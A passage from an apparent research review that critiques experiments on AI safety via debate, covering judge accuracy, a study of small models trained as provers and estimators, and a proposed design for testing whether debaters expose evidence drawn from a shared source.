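The paper presents the second row as evidence that the benefit carries over to related subjects, but with a p-value of 1.0, this has no statistical support. The comparison for the two models didn't control for what they already believed. Debate seems to have helped people and GPT-5.2, while the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance.

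These figures measure how often the judges chose the right answer, not whether any debater exposed an overlap. A judge who corrected Alice's forecast from 92.7% to 84.5% would still predict a default, so the correction wouldn't change the accuracy of the verdict. The same limitation applies to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which tested whether a weak judge could label a stronger model's answers more reliably after a debate than after a consultancy or after seeing the answer alone.

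In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) came closer to testing how debaters handle dependent subclaims. They trained small language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, as provers and estimators on multiple-choice questions about long texts. Larger models checked the final subclaims. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and its prover's average reward was mostly negative. The larger trained models didn't learn reliably either, and the subclaims often had little to do with the claims they were meant to support.

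Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the training method, not just the size of the models. But they also list small models, shallow debates and weak supervision of the subclaims among the likely causes, and the experiment doesn't establish which of these were responsible. They didn't measure obfuscation, and they acknowledge that the prover was free to produce redundant subclaims. Their training also scored the estimator on each subclaim separately, so it didn't reward learning which subclaims were right or wrong together.

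*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) uses a design that researchers could adapt to test whether debate exposes redundant reasons. A language model writes each speech from a fixed plan of facts and numbered pieces of evidence, while a separate plan changes only the style. Researchers could instead keep the style fixed and vary whether two of the numbered pieces came from one source. They would need to record whether the opponent identified the shared source, how often it falsely alleged one, and how much the judge's probability changed.
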